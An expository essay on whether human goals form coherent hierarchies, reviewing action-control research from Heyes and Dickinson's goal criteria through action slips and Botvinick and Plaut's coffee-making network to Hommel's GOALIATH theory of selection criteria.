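# Coherent goal hierarchies or composites of selection criteria: what the evidence on human action control shows

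## What a goal is and what it would mean for goals to be coherent

Action control is the part of psychology that studies how people choose, start, monitor and correct what they do. Most work in the field, like most everyday talk, explains actions by goals. For example, a woman walks to the station because she wants to catch a train. On this view, a person has a definite goal, breaks it into subgoals and works through them. The psychologist Bernhard Hommel has proposed instead that what people call a goal is a loose collection of demands that may have no common origin, and that a person performs whichever action best meets those demands at the moment.

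*GOALIATH* (Hommel, 2021) uses packing a bag as one of its examples. Suppose a man is packing for a holiday. He has to be quick, he is packing with his sister, and the bag is small. On the usual account, he has one goal, to pack the bag, which is part of the larger goal of going on holiday. Speed, company and space only affect how he does it. On Hommel's account, each of these demands may have its own source, such as a taxi on its way or his fondness for his sister, and "packing the bag" is a convenient name for the combination. Both accounts fit everything he does while packing. To choose between them, we need a definition of "goal" strict enough that some behaviour fails it, and we need to specify what we mean by "coherent", which can mean at least four different things.

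### Goals and goal-directed action

In 1996 the psychologists Austin and Vancouver surveyed the many uses of the word "goal" in their field and settled on a broad definition, quoted by Hommel, of goals as "internal representations of desired states", where a state can be an outcome, an event or a process. "Internal" means that the goal is in the agent, not in an observer's interpretation. "Desired" separates a goal from a prediction, since a traveller can foresee missing a train without aiming to miss it. The representation must also affect behaviour if it is to explain anything, so a goal is an internal representation of a desired outcome that guides what an agent does.

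In 1990, Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for telling whether an agent has a goal, with animals in mind. An action meets the belief criterion if the agent shows that it knows how the action relates to its outcome, and the desire criterion if the agent shows that it in some sense wants that outcome. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) distinguishes the two by their content: beliefs are about which states of the world are most probable, and desires are about which are most valuable. Experimenters test for belief by changing whether the action still produces the outcome, and for desire by changing the outcome's value. In both cases, they check whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

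*Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning*, a study of psychosis, used a human version of this test. Participants tilted a vending machine left or right with a joystick and learned which outcome each tilt produced, until they could answer six test questions in a row. The experimenters then told them that one outcome was now worth fewer credits and let them tilt the machine freely, without showing them any results. A participant who now favoured the other tilt must have combined a remembered fact (this tilt gives that outcome) with the new valuation, because nothing during the test could have taught the shift.

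Behaviour can meet one criterion without meeting the other. In *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory*, rats that had received the drug MK-801 still adjusted their responding when the food lost value, but seemed insensitive to changes in whether responding produced it. By the two-criterion test, their behaviour was no longer fully goal-directed. The remaining behaviour may have been Pavlovian, a learned reaction to signals of food.

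The belief criterion also rules out some behaviour that looks purposeful. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a pigeon that pecked at a signal which had always come before food. The experimenters then made pecking cancel the food. The pecking died away because the signal no longer predicted food. But once the bird stopped pecking, food followed the signal again, and the pecking came back. The bird went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. A pigeon that pecked because it believed that pecking produced food should not have resumed just when not pecking had begun to bring food.

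Heyes and Dickinson also warn of the opposite mistake. A shift from hunger to thirst changes how rats work for sugar solution, but only if the rats have previously consumed both the solution and food pellets while thirsty. A researcher who didn't give the rats that experience would see no change and wrongly conclude that desire played no part.

### Why purposeful-looking behaviour proves little

People attribute goals far more freely than these tests allow. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed 34 students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved in and around a rectangle with a section that opened like a door. They asked the students only to write down what happened. One student described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, though even she called the large triangle "he" near the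 end. The other 33 saw living beings, mostly people but birds in two cases, and 19 of them told a connected story, typically of two men fighting over a girl. The shapes were cardboard cutouts that Heider and Simmel moved a little between exposures, so the only goals behind the film were the experimenters'.

In two further experiments they asked what "kind of a person" each shape was, a question that implied the shapes were people. The first experiment is more informative because its instruction was open. *Perception in dynamic scenes* (2019) notes that later research has identified basic visual properties that can make shapes seem animate. An impression of animacy that depends on how something moves is poor evidence about what is inside it.

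In his 1984 book *Vehicles*, Valentino Braitenberg designed machines, as thought experiments, that would produce such movements by themselves. One has two light sensors at the front and two motors at the back, and each sensor speeds up the motor on its own side. If there is a lamp to its left, the left sensor receives more light, the left wheel turns faster, and the vehicle swings right, away from the lamp. If the wires are crossed, the right wheel turns faster, and the vehicle veers towards the lamp and speeds up as it approaches. Smart (2020) plots both paths in *Planet Braitenberg*. Braitenberg called these behaviours fear and aggression, a joke that depends on the reader knowing exactly what the machine contains. It has no representation of reaching or escaping the lamp. It also could not pass either of Heyes and Dickinson's tests, because it stores no relation between movement and result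 that experience could revise, and no outcome whose value an experimenter could lower.

Hommel applies the warning to his own colleagues. Researchers see behaviour that makes sense in light of a goal, conclude that the goal exists in the person's head, and then, circularly, use it to explain the behaviour. Experiments are needed to find out whether anything in the agent corresponds to the goal. Heyes and Dickinson reach a similar point from biology. Evolution fits animals to their normal surroundings, so even behaviour that doesn't depend on beliefs or desires will look rational there. It can be distinguished from behaviour that does depend on them only when someone changes how actions and outcomes are connected. The vehicles show only that goal-like movement is possible without goals, which leaves open whether people work that way.

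Some motivation researchers still find the concept of a goal useful. Gollwitzer (2018), in *The Goal Concept*, defends it as a powerful tool for building theories, and it has helped researchers produce new findings. In one experiment, people who wanted to be environmentally responsible recycled less after praise for buying green products than after criticism. Gollwitzer thinks the praise made them feel they had already come closer to being the kind of person they wanted to be. A theory based only on people's existing self-image, without the idea of an identity they are striving for, would not obviously predict this. Hommel objects that researchers in this tradition show that the goals people report matter without asking what those goals consist of. The two positions are partly compatible, because a concept can predict behaviour well even if what it refers to lacks a coherent internal structure.

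### How to read a reaction-time experiment

Much of the evidence about these inner workings consists of small differences in speed. The Stroop task is the best-known way to produce such a difference. Participants see colour words in coloured ink and name the ink colour, ignoring the word. On some trials the word and ink agree (the word "red" in red ink), and on others they conflict (the word "red" in green ink, where the correct answer is "green"). The experimenter measures the time in milliseconds from when the word appears to when the participant starts to answer aloud, and averages over many trials. The numbers below are invented, and four trials per condition are far too few for a real study.

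| Invented data | Reaction times (ms) | Mean (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Word and ink agree | 600, 640, 610, 630 | 620 |
| Word and ink conflict | 700, 750, 690, 740 | 720 |

The difference, 720 − 620 = 100 ms, is a compatibility effect, which means that people respond faster or more accurately when two sources of information point to the same response. Both conditions use the same words and the same inks, and only the pairing changes, so subtracting one time from the other should cancel out the time it takes to see the display and move the mouth. The remaining 100 ms comes from the relation between word and ink. The word must therefore have affected processing before the answer began, even though the instructions made it irrelevant. Researchers commonly place such influences in response selection, the step between perceiving a stimulus and moving, when a person chooses the response.

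A neutral condition can further divide the effect into slowing from conflict and speeding from agreement. If participants needed 640 ms to name the colour of a row of crosses (again an invented figure), conflict would have slowed them by 80 ms and agreement would have sped them up by 20 ms. Researchers also need to check error rates, because if people were faster when word and ink agreed but also made more mistakes there, they might have been responding less carefully.

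The 100 ms difference does not show why the word had any influence. Many theorists attribute the effect to a failure of attentional control. It could also arise because adults have read so much that seeing a word brings its name to mind whatever they are trying to do. Hommel suspects that participants remain curious despite their instructions, and he cites experiments in which making the irrelevant information less uncertain drastically reduced its influence. That result supports his explanation, but a plain Stroop effect would look the same under all three. A compatibility effect establishes that some information influenced a response, but finding out whether a goal was responsible requires a further experiment.

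### What guides action from inside

Hommel cites three groups of findings as reasons for keeping part of the idea of a goal, and the first includes compatibility effects. People seem to anticipate the perceivable effects of their movements, such as the feel of a key or a light coming on. Wilfried Kunde found in 2001 that people start a response sooner when the effect that will follow it matches the response in position or meaning. For example, a left-hand key might switch on a lamp on the left in one block of trials and on the right in another, and people would press it sooner in the first block. The lamp lights up only after the press, so the light itself can't speed the press, but expecting it can. Brain imaging by Simone Kühn and colleagues fits this account. Before movements that bring up pictures of faces or houses, participants activate brain areas that code for faces or houses. Hommel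 concedes that this activity could be a by-product that plays no part in causing the movement. The reaction times are harder to explain that way, though an expectation could affect how fast a movement starts without selecting the movement.

People also react to their own errors. Someone who presses the wrong key often presses the right one straight away, and even those who don't correct themselves respond more slowly on the next trial. To do this, they probably need some representation of what the action should have been to compare with what happened. But neither anticipation nor error correction requires desire. Hommel points out that even when a stimulus triggers a response directly, the response could come with a prediction of its result and a check on that prediction.

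The evidence for desire is that people behave differently in the same situation. The same plate of food attracts a hungry person and leaves a full one indifferent, and even very sociable people sometimes want to be alone. Alone, this is perhaps the weakest of the three observations. One of Braitenberg's vehicles would also vary its behaviour if a fuel gauge were wired into it, though nothing in it would represent a desired outcome. The case for goals rests on all three observations together. People represent outcomes in advance, compare them with what happens, and value them differently from one hour to the next, which comes close to what Austin and Vancouver meant by a goal. These observations do not show how many goals a person has or how they fit together.

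### Four claims about coherence

Hommel's conclusion goes a good deal further than the three findings. He thinks it unrealistic that agents have "single, definable, and coherent goals, organized into recognizable hierarchies". He adds that the demands on an action differ in origin, and that the outcome need not be especially coherent or rational. Someone who defends coherent goals against him could be defending any of four claims:

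- One goal is active at a time. While the man packs, only packing affects what he does, and his hunger has no influence until he has finished.
- Goals form a hierarchy, in which higher goals contain or control lower ones. Going on holiday includes packing the bag and loading the car, and packing includes folding the shirts.
- The demands on an action have a common source. Speed, company and space all matter to the man because of the holiday.
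- Choices are consistent with one another. If he would rather take boots than a coat, and a coat rather than an umbrella, he does not leave the boots behind to make room for the umbrella.

Evidence against one of these need not count against the others. Suppose an experiment showed that the man's hunger affects which things he reaches for while he packs. More than one goal would then be active, but each could still head an orderly hierarchy. Conversely, people might pursue unrelated goals strictly one at a time, with no hierarchy among them.

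Whether a person's goals have a common source is also separate from whether his choices are consistent. The man may hurry because of the taxi and involve his sister because he enjoys her company, yet trade minutes against company at a steady rate, so that his choices fit together. (Exactly when one set of preferences can describe such a person is a mathematical question.) Or he may care only about the holiday but keep changing his mind about the coat because he keeps misjudging the weather.

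Defenders of the usual view do not all hold the whole set either. Heckhausen and Gollwitzer's "Rubicon" model of action describes a person who deliberates among wishes and then turns one into a binding goal. Hommel takes the tradition behind this model to hold that only one goal survives the deliberation. But Gollwitzer notes that people often resume activities they began earlier, or act on a goal they had put off for lack of opportunity, without forming the goal again. So a person can be committed to several goals at once, and the disagreement is over whether the goals on hold influence what that person is doing now.

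A Stroop effect could be relevant to that disagreement if curiosity about the word is a rival goal that the goal of naming the colour has not suppressed. It is irrelevant to whether colour naming belongs to a larger plan, such as earning course credit, or whether the same participant would choose consistently between two holidays.

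## How a hierarchy of goals would control action, and what action slips say about it

Making a cup of instant coffee takes a few dozen small actions, and several of them are repeated. A person may stir after adding the coffee, the sugar and the cream, and the next action is different each time. In 1951 the psychologist Karl Lashley pointed out that the simplest theory of sequences, in which each action triggers the next, cannot explain repeated actions like these, because having just stirred does not determine what to do next. He concluded that people must also have some broader representation of the sequence they are carrying out.

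Most theorists since then have assumed that this representation is a hierarchy, in which making coffee contains adding sugar, which contains tearing open the packet. If they are right, the hierarchy explains how higher goals contain or control lower ones. But if a system without such a hierarchy could also make coffee, and make the same mistakes as people, orderly everyday behaviour would be much weaker evidence that higher goals do this.

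### Loops and schemas

In 1960, George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram proposed a mechanism called the test-operate-test-exit loop. The person compares the present state of the world with a desired state. If the two differ, the person acts to reduce the difference and compares again. When they match, the loop ends and the person moves on. When someone sweetens coffee, for example, the test is whether the coffee is sweet enough, and the operation is adding a spoonful of sugar.

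An operation can itself consist of loops, which makes the arrangement hierarchical. To add a spoonful, the person scoops until the spoon is full and then tips it until it is empty, and each of these steps has its own test. The person tastes the coffee again only when both inner loops have ended. Several goals are therefore active at once, but each inner loop runs only because an outer loop started it. If all behaviour worked like this, the goals active at any time would have a common source.

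More recent models in this tradition describe the test in more detail. Hommel explains that in these models a goal produces both a command to the muscles and a prediction of what the person should then see and feel, and the error is the mismatch between prediction and result. He finds that the models explain well how people know whether an action has succeeded, but barely explain how a goal leads to one movement rather than another. The 1960 loop has the same gap, since it specifies when to stop adding sugar but not how wanting sweeter coffee moves a hand towards the sugar bowl.

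In the 1980s Donald Norman and Tim Shallice approached that problem with the idea of a schema, a learned routine that runs as a single unit. *A neurally plausible schema-theoretic approach to modelling cognitive dysfunction and neurophysiological markers* gives the example of changing down a gear. The driver presses the clutch, moves the gear stick while touching the accelerator, and slowly releases the clutch. Part of learning to drive is turning these steps into one routine.

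The sight of an unopened sugar packet can activate the schema for tearing it open, and so can an active higher-level schema, such as the one for adding sugar. Schemas for incompatible actions inhibit one another until one is strong enough to run. Norman and Shallice called this process contention scheduling and thought it sufficient for routine behaviour. For unfamiliar situations they added a supervisory system, which acts only indirectly, by strengthening or weakening schemas. A man making coffee for a friend who has just given up sugar would need the supervisory system to keep him from adding sugar, as he has done hundreds of times.

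Richard Cooper and Shallice turned contention scheduling into a working computer model of coffee-making in 2000. The top unit stands for the whole task, the units below it for subtasks such as adding sugar, and the bottom units for simple actions such as picking something up. "Goal nodes" between the levels pass activation to a unit only once the earlier steps are complete. A higher unit stays active until its subgoals are achieved, while a bottom unit inhibits itself as soon as it fires.

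Botvinick and Plaut, in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies* (2004), object that Cooper and Shallice specified no mechanism for this gating. Something has to track which steps are complete, and that tracking is a large part of what the model was supposed to explain. Hommel similarly complains that the goals in such models are switches that somehow "know" when to turn a schema on.

### Parts of an action and levels of control

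Another problem is that theorists derive the hierarchy from descriptions of actions. As *Everyday robotic action* points out, nobody disputes that people can describe a holiday trip as steps within steps, but the description need not match how the traveller's mind is organised. A historian can similarly divide a war into campaigns and the campaigns into battles, even if one of the battles began by accident and was never part of a plan.

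Sebo Uithol and colleagues argued in 2012 that researchers had been treating two kinds of hierarchy as one. In a part-whole hierarchy, the lower items are parts of the higher one, as packing is part of going on holiday. In a control hierarchy, one process sets the parameters of another. For example, a traveller's estimate of when the taxi will arrive might determine how fast he folds his shirts, but the folding is not part of the estimate. Going on holiday cannot cause packing in this way, because packing is part of it. Uithol and colleagues suggested ordering control processes by how long they last, with the more stable ones at the higher levels.

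A researcher can draw up a part-whole hierarchy just by watching someone pack and dividing the activity into steps. But to establish a control hierarchy, the researcher has to change the supposed higher process and check whether the lower one changes with it.

Work by Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner on how people identify their own actions falls somewhere in between. The same movement can be described as quenching one's thirst, having a soft drink or lifting a glass. According to their review, which Hommel cites, people monitor their actions at one level of description. They tend towards the more general description when several are available and switch to a more detailed one when something goes wrong. Someone making coffee would think of it as making coffee until the sugar packet would not tear, and then as tearing a packet.

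Hommel takes this as evidence that the levels are different ways of controlling an action as well as describing it. He also cites research on handwriting, in which practice moves control from single strokes to letters and then to words. His interpretation seems plausible, but it gives only limited support to a control hierarchy. A shift from one level of description to another does not show that both levels are active together, or that the higher one directs the lower.

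### Levels in the frontal cortex

In 2003 Etienne Koechlin and colleagues looked for the levels more directly by scanning people's brains as they pressed buttons in response to stimuli. They varied how much the correct response depended on the stimulus itself, on a cue that accompanied it, and on an earlier instruction that applied to a whole block of trials. All three affected activity in the premotor cortex, near the back of the frontal lobe. Further forward, only the cue and the instruction affected activity, and further forward still, only the instruction did. Koechlin and colleagues interpreted this as a cascade in which the front regions control those behind them.

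Such a cascade would produce the nested pattern, and the ordering by duration resembles the one Uithol and colleagues later proposed. But brain activity alone is weak evidence that one region directs another, and the levels in this experiment were rules for choosing a button, not goals with subgoals.

José Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues, including Botvinick, tested for subgoals in 2011. Participants played a game in which they steered a truck to a package and then delivered the package to a house. On some trials the package jumped to a new place. Some of these jumps moved it further from the truck without lengthening the whole route to the house. Such a jump should not matter to someone who cares only about the delivery. Yet both electrical recordings and brain imaging showed responses like those that follow an unexpected loss of reward.

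That is good evidence that people track progress towards a subgoal separately from progress towards the goal it serves. But the experimenters had made the subgoal explicit, and the participants had to steer continuously through a game they did not know well. Making coffee takes much less attention, and a representation people need in an unfamiliar game may play no part in a familiar routine.

Mazzone (2015), in *Constructing the context through goals and schemata*, follows the neuroscientist Joaquín Fuster in describing a motor hierarchy in the brain that rises to the prefrontal cortex, and identifies goals with the schemas at its top. The paper is mainly about how listeners work out what speakers mean, and Mazzone offers this account of goals as an assumption, without new data on action.

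### How routine actions go wrong

Familiar routines are hard to study because people perform them almost perfectly. Much of the evidence therefore comes from action slips, actions that depart from what the person intended, usually during routine activity. James Reason asked people to keep diaries of their slips. In one example, a person walking through the back porch to the car stopped and put on Wellington boots and a gardening jacket. In 1890, William James had described very absent-minded people who go to their bedroom to dress for dinner, take off one garment after another and end up in bed.

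Reason sorted errors of sequence into three groups. In a perseveration, a person repeats a completed step, such as adding sugar to coffee again. In an omission, the person skips a subtask and goes straight to a later one. In an intrusion, part of another task appears, as when someone making tea adds cream as they would to coffee. Reason counted doing the right thing to the wrong object as a separate kind of error. Norman called a lapse "capture" when it follows a series of actions shared by two tasks, as happened to the absent-minded diners.

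Slips are most common when people are distracted, and they cluster at points where the same situation can lead to different actions. The mistaken actions usually form a familiar sequence, performed in its normal order, and people slip from a rarer task into a more frequent one more often than the reverse.

Reason and Norman both explained the clustering by attention. They held that people can act with little attention between decision points, but have to check where they are at each one, and slip when they fail to. *Effects of proactive control and reward incentives on the inhibition* describes how practice links actions so closely that starting the first sets off the rest, and some slips clearly arise in this way. Hierarchical models instead attribute slips to a higher schema having too little influence on the ones below it, or to rival schemas inhibiting each other too little.

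Brain damage can cause a far more severe form of these slips, which some researchers call action disorganisation syndrome. Myrna Schwartz and colleagues followed one patient, H.H., as he made instant coffee with his breakfast. About a month after the disorder began, roughly half of his actions belonged to no completed subtask, and that share fell gradually over the following month. Across studies, omissions make up 30 to 40% of such patients' errors and errors of sequence about 20%. Patients also add unrelated actions or use the wrong object, for example by stirring with something other than the spoon. Omissions are about as common as errors of sequence or substitutions among patients who make few errors, but they are the large majority among those who make the most. Schwartz and colleagues suggested that the disorder may exaggerate the same processes that cause ordinary slips.

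All this suggests stored schemas, but it may not be direct evidence of them. When someone adds sugar a second time, and does it perfectly, a unit for adding sugar seems to have run at the wrong moment.

### A network with no unit for adding sugar

Botvinick and Plaut tested that inference by building a system that contains no such unit. It is a neural network, a set of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. One group of units represents the features of whatever object the simulated coffee-maker is looking at or holding, such as a torn packet or a cup of brown liquid. Another group has one unit for each possible action, such as pouring, stirring or looking at the spoon. Between these two groups are 50 internal units. The activation of each internal or action unit depends on the units that feed into it:

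a_j = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ_i a_i w_ij))

Here a_j is the activation of unit j, a_i is the activation of a unit connected to it, and w_ij is the strength, or weight, of that connection. The formula turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. For example, a total of 0 gives 0.5, and a total of 2 gives about 0.88. At each step the most active action unit determines what happens, and a separate program updates the scene accordingly.

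The network is recurrent because its internal units also receive their own activations from the previous step. These earlier activations provide the broader context that Lashley called for. In the simulation, a cup of coffee looks the same with or without sugar, but the internal pattern can differ between the two cases because it carries traces of earlier steps.

Botvinick and Plaut trained the network on four versions of coffee-making, with sugar added before or after cream and taken from a packet or a bowl, and on two versions of tea-making. They added 267 single-step examples of what a person could sensibly do in a given situation, such as putting down something already in the hand. After each training sequence, a learning procedure adjusted the weights to reduce the difference between the network's output and the correct actions. Nothing in the examples marked where one subtask ended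 and the next began.

After 20,000 passes through the examples, the network made no errors in 300 test runs. In 100 of these, the experimenters didn't tell it which drink to make, and it made coffee 55 times and tea 45 times. Its internal patterns show how it kept track of where it was in a task. When it added sugar from a packet, the patterns went through nearly the same series of changes in both tasks, but those for tea were slightly offset from those for coffee. The offset was enough to lead to different actions after the sugar was added.

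The same property helps with a case that is awkward for schema hierarchies. Suppose a waiter has three regular customers, who take no sugar, one spoonful and two. A single schema for adding sugar cannot vary the amount, while separate schemas do not capture how much the routines have in common. Botvinick and Plaut retrained the network on all three orders, and it made each without error, using very similar internal patterns wherever the routines overlapped. They accept that theorists could extend a schema hierarchy to cope with such cases, but the network is sensitive to context without any extension.

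### How the network slips

Botvinick and Plaut imitated distraction by adding small random disturbances to the network's internal pattern after each step. Most of the resulting errors came at transitions between subtasks, and the action sequences that the network misplaced were mostly intact. It added sugar twice, left out the sugar or the cream, and put cream in tea.

The last of these errors also depended on practice, as it does in people. The odds of adding cream to tea were 0.02 when the training contained five times as much tea-making as coffee-making, 0.07 with equal amounts, and 0.15 with five times as much coffee-making.

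Adding sugar twice is an example of how these errors arise. After adding the cream, the network should be in the internal state for coffee that already contains sugar. The state for unsweetened coffee is very similar, and if random disturbance pushes the network closer to that state, the next action is to look for the sugar. The drift typically begins several steps earlier but has no visible effect at first, because adding cream takes the same movements whether or not the coffee contains sugar.

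Larger disturbances made the network resemble Schwartz's patients. Errors began to appear inside subtasks, and the share of actions belonging to no completed subtask rose smoothly from zero to 58%. Omissions made up a larger share of errors as the total number of errors rose. Cooper and Shallice's 2000 model had not reproduced that rise in omissions, and it needed special mechanisms to repeat a whole subtask after doing something else.

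The match with patients is looser than this suggests. At one of the higher levels of disturbance, omissions made up 77% of the network's errors, about twice the usual share in patients, although the worst affected patients do make mostly omissions. Part of the rise in omissions also depends on the training examples the experimenters chose. When the internal pattern became badly distorted, the network produced actions that had appeared in many situations, such as putting things down, and left out more specific ones, such as opening the cream. The general actions were common partly because the 267 extra examples included them wherever they were physically possible. Botvinick and Plaut regard this bias as a prediction about patients, who do spend a lot of time toying with objects, but no one had formally tested it at the time.

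### Interrupting people at the right moment

Because of this drift, a disturbance should cause more slips midway through a subtask than near its end. Halfway through adding cream, the network's internal patterns for sweetened and unsweetened coffee are more alike than at either end, so a disturbance there can more easily turn one into the other. When Botvinick and Plaut disturbed the network for a single step near the end of a subtask, it made no errors. The same disturbance in the middle caused many errors, which appeared at the next transition. If slips came from failing to check one's place at a decision point, a distraction just before that point should instead do the most harm.

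Botvinick and Plaut report that Botvinick and Bylsma tested the prediction on people and confirmed it. Twenty-two students each made 50 cups of coffee per session, and four of them came back for a second session. On 80% of the cups, the experimenter interrupted them with a subtraction problem about money, either in the middle of a subtask, just after they had poured in an ingredient, or at the end of it, just after they had stirred. The students then added something twice or left something out on 4.0% of the cups interrupted in the middle of a subtask and 0.9% of those interrupted at the end. They made no such errors on cups without an interruption.

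These percentages come from only 23 errors, five of which the students caught as they were reaching for the wrong thing. An interruption before stirring also leaves people unsure whether they have stirred, which could have confused them about the rest. But when the experimenters looked only at sessions with errors and left out every cup with a stirring mistake, the difference was larger, at 4.9% against 0.5%.

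A schema hierarchy could explain part of this result. If distraction can corrupt the record of which subgoals are complete, an interruption in the middle of a subtask could lead to an error at its end. The hierarchy would need a further assumption to explain why interruptions in the middle are worse, whereas in the network the difference follows from what it learned. The experiment therefore favours the network over the checking theory and the hierarchical models of the time, though it does not rule out a better hierarchical model.

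### The dispute over stored goals

Cooper and Shallice replied in a detailed 2006 critique that people's flexibility requires explicit schemas and goals that help cause behaviour. Botvinick and Plaut (2006), in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*, answered that the critique had mistaken several superficial implementation details for fundamental theoretical points. Cooper and Shallice (2006), in *Structured representations in the control of behavior cannot be so easily dismissed*, rejected that defence and raised concerns about the changes Botvinick and Plaut had since made to the network.

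Both sides agree that the network makes slips in the way Botvinick and Plaut described, but they disagree about what it leaves out. Cooper and Shallice rebuilt the network independently from the published description, and *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* reports that the rebuilt version reproduced four key findings when its context units were disturbed.

Learning is one weak point of the network, which needed about 10,000 passes through the examples before all its responses were correct. Training it on one task at a time could also have erased what it had learned about another. Botvinick and Plaut suggest that the brain avoids this by storing new routines quickly in one system and replaying them to a slower one, but they acknowledge that the theory behind this is contested. Their learning procedure also includes steps with no known counterpart in the brain.

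The more serious objection concerns goals. *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* lists two major shortcomings of the network, its implausible training and its inability to explain goal-directed behaviour, and proposes learning from reward as a remedy for both. Botvinick and Plaut have a partial answer. The network repeats the sipping action until the cup is empty, much as a test-operate-test-exit loop would, and it uses the sugar packet and the sugar bowl interchangeably, although it had seen both ways of adding sugar in training. It would also fail the desire test described by Heyes and Dickinson, because it doesn't represent the value of any outcome. If the drinker came to dislike sugar, the network would keep adding it until someone retrained the network.

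People adapt more quickly than that. *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory*, a thesis on the same dispute, reports two experiments in which people adapted routine procedures to changing circumstances quite readily, and in which something besides how often steps had occurred together influenced their choices. This would not surprise Botvinick and Plaut, who accept that people sometimes use explicit goals and suggest that units representing desired states could be added to the network. They claim only that routine behaviour does not always depend on such representations, and give the example of someone who goes for a walk out of restlessness, or because it is two o'clock, with no particular result in mind.

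*We do as we construe* reports signs of hierarchical control in tasks where the higher level did not determine the steps or their order. A schema that specifies its component actions could not have produced that control. People seem able to treat a stretch of behaviour as one task without having a plan of its parts.

Slips bear mainly on the part-whole hierarchy. The network misplaces an intact sugar routine without having any internal counterpart of that routine, which undermines the inference from such slips that the parts of an action have counterparts in the system that produces it. The idea of a control hierarchy is much less affected. The network's internal pattern carries information about the whole task while the scene changes at every step, and this information determines which of several possible actions follows a given scene. If longer-lasting states are the higher levels of control,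 as Uithol and colleagues propose, then the network has a control hierarchy of sorts, although the same 50 units hold all of it. Slips cannot show whether the longer-lasting states in people represent desired outcomes, since the network makes slips and has no desires. The truck game is better evidence on that point, because the jumping package changed only the prospects of a subgoal.

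## How selection criteria pick out an action

Botvinick and Plaut's network selects each step of making coffee without representing what that step leads to. Hommel, by contrast, assumes that people store actions together with their effects and choose between actions by those effects. He calls his theory GOALIATH, for the claim that goals guide intentional actions through criteria. The theory uses selection criteria rather than a representation of a whole goal. These criteria are active feature codes, such as "fast" or "edible", that favour actions whose known effects have those features.

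### How a movement becomes an action

GOALIATH builds on ideomotor theory, the nineteenth-century idea that people produce a movement by anticipating its perceivable effects. They must first learn which effects follow which movements. Suppose an infant's hand happens to close around a cup. While the motor pattern for the movement is still active, she sees and feels the result, which activates feature codes for "grasp" and "cup". Because the pattern and the codes are active together, they join into an event file. From then on, activating one part of the file tends to activate the rest, so anticipating the feel of the cup can set off the grasping movement.

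In Hommel's view, infants acquire possible goals as they find out what their movements do, whereas the usual view is that they have goals from birth but can't yet control their bodies well enough to reach them. The event file can also record the situation, how hard the action was and how it felt. The original theory required the person to think of the effect, but Hommel's account requires only that the effect code become active, whether or not the person is aware of it.

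Ideomotor theory says little about how people know that an action has worked, which is what comparator models, the modern relatives of the test-operate-test-exit loop, explain best. Hommel combines the two by using the same effect codes to select a movement and to check its result:

1. Some feature codes are active enough to serve as criteria, for whatever reason.
2. Each criterion activates every event file that contains its feature.
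3. The files compete, and the one that best matches the criteria usually determines the movement.
4. The effect codes in that file predict what the person should see and feel, and any mismatch with what happens is the error.

This fills the gap in the 1960 loop between wanting an outcome and making a movement, because one file now contains both the motor pattern and the code for its effect. Hommel did not build a working model of GOALIATH, but he notes that existing computer models already contain most of its parts.

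### Picking up a cup

In Hommel's main example, a right-handed person has learned to pick up a cup with her right hand, her left hand and her right foot. All three event files contain "grasp" and "cup", but they differ in how fast and easy the action was and how well it turned out. If the active criteria are "grasp", "cup", "fast" and "easy", they activate all three files to some extent. The right-hand file matches best, so she uses her right hand.

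*Towards a Unitary Approach to Human Action Control* (Hommel and Wiers) gives an earlier version of the example. There the criteria are "grasp", "cup" and "successful", which fit both hands but not the foot. If the person is in a hurry or exhausted, "fast" or "easy" also becomes active and favours the right hand. Even if she is hurrying to an appointment that has nothing to do with the cup, "fast" affects the choice in the same way as "cup" does. *Modern Ideomotor Theory of Goal-Directed Action is not What You Think* (Hommel and Eder, 2024) notes that if her right hand is full, she may use the left or even a foot.

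If the only criterion is to grasp something, all three files match about equally well, and which one wins is largely a matter of chance. People with vague criteria should therefore behave more variably than people with specific ones. A mathematical model would have to specify how near ties resolve and how much each criterion counts. Hommel uses this variability to help explain why people act differently in the same situation. But near ties produce only random variation, so they can't explain predictable differences, such as those between hungry and full people. To explain those, he needs the criteria themselves to change.

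In Hommel and Wiers's account, the selection process also varies with the person's state. In a persistent state, the criteria have a strong influence and the files compete strongly. In a flexible state, both the influence and the competition are weaker, so events unrelated to the current task are more likely to change what the person does. Hommel and Wiers cite evidence that rewards for good performance make people more persistent and that a good mood makes them more flexible and more distractible.

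### Where the criteria come from

In the laboratory, many criteria come from instructions. Suppose an experimenter asks a participant to press the left key when something green appears. On Hommel's account, the participant links the code for green to the code for left, and seeing green then activates "left" as a criterion. An adult probably has thousands of event files containing "left", and selecting one of them would take far too long. But the participant also knows which keys are allowed and keeps their files ready, so the criterion only has to distinguish between two files. Hommel admits that nobody knows exactly how people turn instructions into these links.

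Hunger provides criteria through experience. Over many meals, the feeling of an empty stomach becomes linked to features of food, such as "edible" and "tasty", and to features of actions, such as "bring to mouth". The hungrier the person is, the more active these criteria are. But people differ in how well they notice signals from their bodies, and those who notice them poorly may link eating to the time of day or the sight of food instead. "Edible" can then guide their behaviour even when their bodies don't need food, as when they eat at dinner time whether or not they are hungry.

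Other criteria come from needs that people acquire through upbringing, such as the needs for achievement, power and affiliation described by the psychologist David McClelland. A person with a strong need for achievement would favour actions that show what she can do. Hommel includes these needs in his theory but acknowledges that a "need for achievement" is a name for a pattern in someone's behaviour, so it can't explain why the matching criteria are so active.

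Commitment raises the same difficulty. People who say they are committed to a goal do better at difficult tasks, and the psychologist Kurt Lewin compared commitment to a tension that lasts until the person reaches the goal. Hommel proposes that when people commit to a criterion, it becomes part of how they represent themselves, in what he calls a "Me-file". People perceive themselves whenever they are awake, so these criteria would stay active all day.

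His evidence is that people come to perceive an artificial hand or face as their own if it moves in time with them. This shows that self-perception is flexible, but not that it includes a promise to finish a thesis. The proposal also gives a better explanation of why commitments last than of why they end. A woman who has handed in her thesis still perceives herself all day, so something must remove "finish the thesis" from the file.

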